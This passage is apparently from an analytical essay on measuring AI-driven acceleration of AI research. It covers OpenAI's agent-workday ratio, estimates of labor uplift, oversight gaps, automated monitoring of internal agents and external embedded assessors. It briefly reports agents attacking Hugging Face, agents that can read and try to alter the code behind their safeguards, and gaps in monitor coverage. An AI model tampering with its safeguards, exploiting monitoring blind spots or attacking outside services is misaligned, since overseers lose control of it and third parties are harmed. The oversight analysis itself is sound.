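Anthropic's safety policy includes a threshold that applies when progress is twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to research, and AI is plausibly the reason. The difference between 1.97 and 2 is far smaller than the uncertainty in the estimate. Anthropic said in the filing for its share offering that it "may imminently meet" this threshold, and Cotra thinks it already has. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees with Anthropic that catastrophic risks from the company's mid-July models were low, but finds it plausible that those models had already crossed its early-warning threshold.

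### Setting the estimates beside 3.1

Doubling the pace of progress may require much more labor than a ratio of 3.1 agent-workdays per human workday suggests. Cotra works backward from METR's estimate to the labor required, starting from algorithms that improve two to three times as fast as before. If labor and computing for experiments matter about equally, labor has to grow by the square of that speed-up, or four to nine times. Sustaining the pace for months takes even more labor, and Cotra guesses that the increase needed for today's pace is about tenfold.

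These uplifts can be compared with the agent-workday ratio by asking how much human labor each hour of agent runtime would have to add:

human hours added per agent-hour = (labor uplift − 1) ÷ agent-workday ratio

The table applies each estimate to OpenAI's August ratio. Only the top row's estimate comes from OpenAI. Each of the other rows shows what an agent-hour would have to be worth if OpenAI's researchers had the uplift given in that row's estimate.

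| Source of the estimate | Labor uplift | Human labor added per agent-hour, at a ratio of 3.1 |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI researchers, staff they would give up | 1.67 | 13 minutes |
| Kwa, from Anthropic's code output | 2.5 | 29 minutes |
| Cotra, from METR's estimate for Anthropic | 4 to 9 | 58 minutes to 2 hours 35 minutes |
| Anthropic staff, informal reports | 12 | 3 hours 33 minutes |

OpenAI's researchers answered the survey in the autumn, when agents ran for longer. Using October's figure of 5.7 agent-workdays per researcher per day reduces the 13 minutes in the top row to seven. This is the only row in which the ratio and the uplift come from the same company, and it suggests that a typical agent-hour adds the equivalent of very little human labor. That is plausible for an hour an agent spends watching a training run. The survey's median may also miss much of what the heaviest users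 gain from their agents, while the average runtime includes all the hours those agents run.

By contrast, the estimate based on METR's work, taken at face value, would imply that an agent-hour is worth at least as much as a researcher's hour, unless Anthropic runs far more agents per person than OpenAI did in August. Anthropic may well do so, since press accounts report about 30,000 agents working there at once. But nobody has published an agent-workday ratio for Anthropic or an outside assessment of acceleration at OpenAI. Without both figures for the same company, any conversion from agent runtime to research progress remains a guess.

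The timing is also puzzling. OpenAI's ratio at least tripled between June and mid-August, after months of steep growth in agent use. If Anthropic's use grew in a similar way, one might expect its capability index to curve upward through 2026. But as far as nostalgebraist can tell from sparse data, the index has followed a roughly straight line since late 2025. That fits Cotra's view that maintaining the faster pace takes more and more agent labor, but the line would look much the same if the change came mainly from a new training method.

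## What the ratio says about oversight, and what a checkable version would report

Agent runtime is a poor measure of research output, but it may be a reasonable measure of how much there is to supervise. The ratio counts failed hours and successful hours alike. Failed hours add nothing to OpenAI's research, but they still need supervision, because an agent that is failing at its task can delete a colleague's data or start an expensive training run by mistake.

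At a ratio of 3.1, every hour of human work comes with 3.1 hours of agent activity that a person or a piece of software should check. Tunguz describes an engineer stuck untangling the scrap from "robots that ran all night". If each researcher spent one hour of an eight-hour day checking the agents' work, each minute of checking would have had to cover about 25 minutes of agent activity in mid-August, compared with less than eight before June and about 46 at October's average ratio of 5.7. Researchers who didn't spend more time checking or find faster ways to do it were checking a shrinking share of their agents' work.

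Runtime is also a useful denominator for accidents, as miles driven are for road deaths. Suppose a lab's agents cause two serious incidents in a month when the ratio is 1, and four in a month when it is 3.1, with the same staff. Incidents have doubled, but incidents per agent-hour have fallen by about a third. The lab needs the total to know how much damage it has to deal with, and the rate to know whether its agents are getting safer.

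### Where the supervision reading fails

An automated system does much of the checking of OpenAI's internal coding agents. According to IT Brief UK, it reviews each interaction within 30 minutes of completion, assigns a category and a severity level, and alerts teams so they can investigate. In five months it covered tens of millions of agent sessions. If a person spent one minute reading each of ten million sessions, the work would take about 83 working years, or 200 full-time readers over those five months.

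With a system like this, people's workload depends mainly on the number of alerts. If it flags one session in 10,000, ten million sessions produce 1,000 investigations, whether each session lasts a minute or an hour. Longer sessions could therefore triple the ratio without adding much work for anyone.

Automated review has limits, however. No real session triggered the highest severity level during those five months, which is reassuring only if the system would detect a session that warranted it. A review that begins after an interaction ends cannot stop it. OpenAI expanded its monitoring coverage after its agents attacked Hugging Face in July, so some agent activity had presumably gone unreviewed until then.

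The ratio also gives every hour of agent work the same weight, regardless of risk. An hour spent drawing plots adds as much to the total as an hour spent editing the software that monitors other agents. This matters in practice at OpenAI because internal agents there can read the code behind some safeguards and, in some cases, try to alter it. Hours spent waiting for a training run need hardly any checking, so a ratio meant to measure supervision should exclude them.

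The amount of checking seems to vary between tasks. *Science at the Frontier* (Liao, Shan and Chatterji, 2026) studied more than half a million messages that 1,819 academic scientists sent to ChatGPT. On average, the scientists followed up on about a third of their requests, asking for clarification, checks or revisions. Within the same kind of task, they followed up more often when the request needed more scientific expertise. Supervising an agent is different from chatting with a model, but the same pattern probably holds. If so, a lab that moves its agents from routine jobs to expert ones will have more to check, even if its ratio stays the same.

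Because the ratio averages over the whole research organization, it doesn't show how supervision is divided among people. In the invented team where one person ran 22 agent-workdays a day, that person was responsible for 176 hours of agent activity a day, while the team's ratio of 3.1 works out to 24.8 hours per person. Some colleagues had far less to supervise. A safety engineer who investigates alerts all day may start no agents, and would then add only a human workday to the ratio, making the supervision load look lighter.

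The ratio therefore cannot be used to work out how many hours of checking OpenAI needs. Its growth is more informative, because when runtime per person triples in a summer, either automated review has to handle most of the increase, people have to check more, or more of the agents' work goes unchecked.

### Oversight needed and oversight achieved

Chan and colleagues built their framework for measuring automated AI research around this problem. It covers how much of the research AI carries out, how this affects progress, and how it affects oversight. Under progress, they ask whether safety research speeds up as much as research on capabilities. They define oversight as understanding the research process and exercising informed control over it, for example by reviewing what agents produce. Their main concern is the gap:

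oversight gap = oversight needed − oversight achieved

They treat the capacity for oversight separately, since a company can have enough experts and monitoring tools and still skip the checks to save time or money.

Automation can widen or narrow the gap. Agents produce more code and experiments for people to review, and faster progress makes each decision matter more. Researchers who no longer write code may lose the detailed knowledge they need to spot mistakes in it. But agents leave much fuller records than people do, and a company can monitor them continuously in ways employees would not accept. Researchers could also use the time they save on routine work to check the agents, although they might prefer to start more experiments.

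The agent-workday ratio is relevant to how much oversight a lab needs, but it doesn't measure how much oversight the lab does. A lab that reviews all of its agents' work and a lab that reviews none of it could both report a ratio of 3.1. Chan and colleagues propose 14 metrics, four of which would best supplement the ratio.

**Researcher time.** Software would sort what researchers do on their screens into categories such as writing code, prompting agents and reviewing the results. Dividing review time by agent runtime would give the minutes of review per agent-hour. If researchers spent 90 minutes a day on review, that would be 3.6 minutes per agent-hour at the August ratio and 2.0 at the October average. The software would miss thinking done away from the desk, and many employees would dislike having it on their computers. OpenAI's November post took a step toward this with a section on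 how researchers allocate their time.

**Headcount.** Chan and colleagues would count AI researchers by team and seniority, leaving out people who build products or work in areas such as marketing and law. Without this count, readers can't tell whether a change in the ratio came from the agents or from staffing. If a lab with 1,000 researchers and 3,100 agent-workdays a day laid off half its researchers, the ratio would rise to 6.2 even though the agents did no more work. Each remaining person would have twice as much to supervise. If the lab instead hired another 1,000 researchers, the ratio would fall to 1.55. A lab might hire like this even as automation advanced, because people become more valuable when they do the one part of the work that agents cannot.

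**Computing power.** This metric is the share of a company's computing that goes to each of training, experiments, internal agents, customers and other uses. If the share for internal agents grows relative to the share for customers, the company is probably automating more of its work, not just getting bigger. Like spending, this metric gives more weight to large models. Companies already track their computing closely, but competitors could learn a lot from the figures, and in 2024 many labs stopped disclosing how much computing their main training runs used. Chan and colleagues suggest reporting the figures confidentially to governments.

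Before a high-stakes decision, such as starting a large training run or releasing a model, the people signing off would answer a short survey. It would ask whether AI proposed the options, supplied the analysis or wrote the memo, whether they adopted its recommendation without much change, and who checked it. A recommendation that takes an agent thirty seconds could matter more than a thousand hours of bug fixing, yet add almost nothing to the ratio. OpenAI says that people make these decisions, but a person can sign off on a decision that an agent has largely shaped. The survey's weakness is that researchers may not want to admit how much they relied on AI.

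None of these four metrics shows whether the checking works. To find out, Chan and colleagues propose randomly sampling AI-written code, analyses and monitoring logs, then recording the defects, how serious they were and how long they took to find. If reviewed code had as many serious defects as similar unreviewed code, more hours of the same review would not help much.

### Who benefits from a high ratio

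OpenAI sells the agents whose use it measures. On 8 September, two days after the research post, its chief financial officer, Sarah Friar, repeated the 3.1 figure in OpenAI's business essay. She kept the point that people set priorities and judge results, but left out the warning that research would probably speed up less than the metrics. The essay also says that usage-based products let customers "spend more as they find more value". A customer could easily conclude that a well-run company should run three agent-workdays for every human workday.

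The same essay contains a good argument against using runtime this way. Friar writes that "the result that matters is the completed task", and that better models and hardware can finish a task faster and in fewer attempts. OpenAI's new inference chip, for example, cut response time by a factor of 1.7 to 3.6 in tests on three public models. If agents spent all their runtime waiting for the model, that speedup would reduce a ratio of 3.1 to between 0.9 and 1.8 for the same work.

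If a manager set a target for agent runtime, staff could meet it by leaving agents running overnight. There is no sign that OpenAI has such a target. Even without one, a company that wanted to impress customers or investors could raise the ratio by choosing generous definitions that count every subagent and every hour spent waiting.

Companies may instead want to report a low ratio when the reader is a regulator. Chan and colleagues warn that companies could understate automation for fear that governments will intervene. A company could do this by excluding subagents and waiting time, which would produce a much lower ratio from the same records.

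However, OpenAI admits in its research post that it does "not yet know how to safely get all the way to aligned, full RSI", a line Fortune also picked out. It adds that safety work may not keep pace and that more capable systems can become harder to monitor. OpenAI would have little reason to tell customers this if its only aim were to sell them agents. It also promised to keep reporting on its progress toward RSI even without the legal requirement it has called for, and its November post is evidence that it meant this.

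A legal duty would not by itself make the figures comparable. OpenAI says it will balance disclosure against protecting proprietary information, and every company will strike that balance differently. If the law also left the definitions open, each company could choose the way of measuring time that suited it.

### What to report with the ratio

A company that publishes an agent-workday ratio should start with its two totals, agent-hours and human hours, and then explain how it calculated them.

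| Item | What the company should report |
|---|---|
| Clock rules | When runtime starts and stops, and the longest gap that still counts |
| Subagents | Runtime with and without them, and whether scripted runs count |
| Idle time | Runtime with and without waiting for tools, training runs or people |
| Human denominator | Number and roles of people, hours or days counted, treatment of leave and weekends |
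| Coverage | Estimated share of agent use in the records, and any change since the last report |
| Spread | Median, 90th and 99th percentiles, and the share of runtime from the top tenth of users |
| Success rate | Results by type and length of task, with and without human help, and the share of unclear outcomes |

The success rate needs this much detail because a company could raise its average just by moving its agents to easier work, such as the training-run checks in Udinmwen's figures.

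Two invented companies that both report a ratio of 3.1 show why the other items matter. Company A counts waiting time, which makes up 40% of its runtime, and its headcount includes the 10% of staff who are on leave. Company B excludes waiting time and also excludes subagents, which supply half of its active runtime. Its headcount includes only people at work. Company A's records cover 95% of its agent use, and company B's cover 80%.

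| Adjustment, applied in order | Company A | Company B |
|---|---|---|
| Ratio as reported | 3.10 | 3.10 |
| Leave out waiting time | 1.86 | 3.10 |
| Include subagents | 1.86 | 6.20 |
| Count only people at work | 2.07 | 6.20 |
| Add the agent use missing from the records | 2.18 | 7.75 |

Under common rules, company B uses agents more than three times as heavily as company A.

Most of this information would reveal little about how a company trains its models. Headcount is more sensitive, but outsiders can already estimate some of it from LinkedIn. For oversight, it would also help to know what share of agent-hours the company's monitors cover. OpenAI says its usage metrics miss some agent activity, but it doesn't say whether its monitors miss the same activity.

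### Who could verify the figures

Someone outside the company would have to see the records behind such a report to check it. On 16 November, OpenAI announced agreements with four outside organizations, Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce, in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Their work concerns alignment, safeguards and monitoring, and their announced tasks do not include checking the agent-workday ratio.

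Apollo Research comes closest to the records an assessor would need. According to Apollo's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), six of its staff will spend four months at OpenAI investigating whether models try to subvert the controls on them, including during internal use. If Apollo found such attempts, it would be natural to report them per unit of agent runtime. Mowshowitz (2026) explains in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that METR will examine misbehavior in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run and has preliminarily agreed to test OpenAI's monitoring again. That work could show how well automated review performs, which the ratio cannot. Goodfire will study the inner workings of models, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, and Mowshowitz thinks this looks a lot like contract work.

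METR would be the obvious choice to check the ratio itself, since it has already studied AI use and acceleration at Anthropic. For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, several developers also shared non-public information about how they used and monitored AI internally and how fast they were progressing. METR wrote a private report for each company and a public one, and designed the exercise to be repeated regularly. A future round could apply the same rule for counting time to every company's records.

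It would be fairly simple for an assessor to check the ratio by timing a random sample of agent sessions under the published rules, comparing the results with the company's totals, and using payroll records for the human side. Finding agent use that was never recorded is harder, because no sample of recorded sessions can reveal it. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that many risks depend on the procedures around a model, such as whether monitors cover every place it runs. To find gaps like this, an assessor would have to ask the people who use the agents.

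The pilot's terms are weakest on access to employees and their communications. Altman promised "employee-like access" in September, but NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that none of the assessors can read OpenAI's internal Slack. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four assessors seem free to talk to employees, and that such conversations "help you find your blind spots". If an employee who hasn't been approved in advance contacts Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before any substantive discussion. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to more people, and that it expects to deepen the arrangements over time.

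Apollo also cannot publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently. For example, if an engineer mentioned that a whole team's agents were missing from the usage records, Apollo could report this only if it found the sessions itself or OpenAI confirmed the omission. If OpenAI declined to confirm it, Apollo could disclose that OpenAI had declined.

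Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a stricter limit. Transluce will take no payment for the six-week pilot, and OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee will receive the complete findings, but Transluce may not publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. In mid-August, OpenAI had not yet released GPT-6 Astra, which may have driven much of the summer's rise in agent use. Under a similar rule, an assessor who checked the 3.1 figure then might have been unable to publish the most important findings, those about Astra.

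According to *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026), OpenAI's principles for outside assessors also include time to fix problems before publication. This makes sense for a security flaw, which attackers could exploit. But for a usage figure that may nearly double in two months, a long delay would mostly mean publishing an outdated number.

Governments could do the checking instead. The Institute for Security and Technology notes in its comments on OpenAI's June policy paper that the company's plan relies on private assessors, which would mean building an industry from scratch. It suggests that a government-run assessment could be faster and more independent, since there are only about five leading labs to cover.
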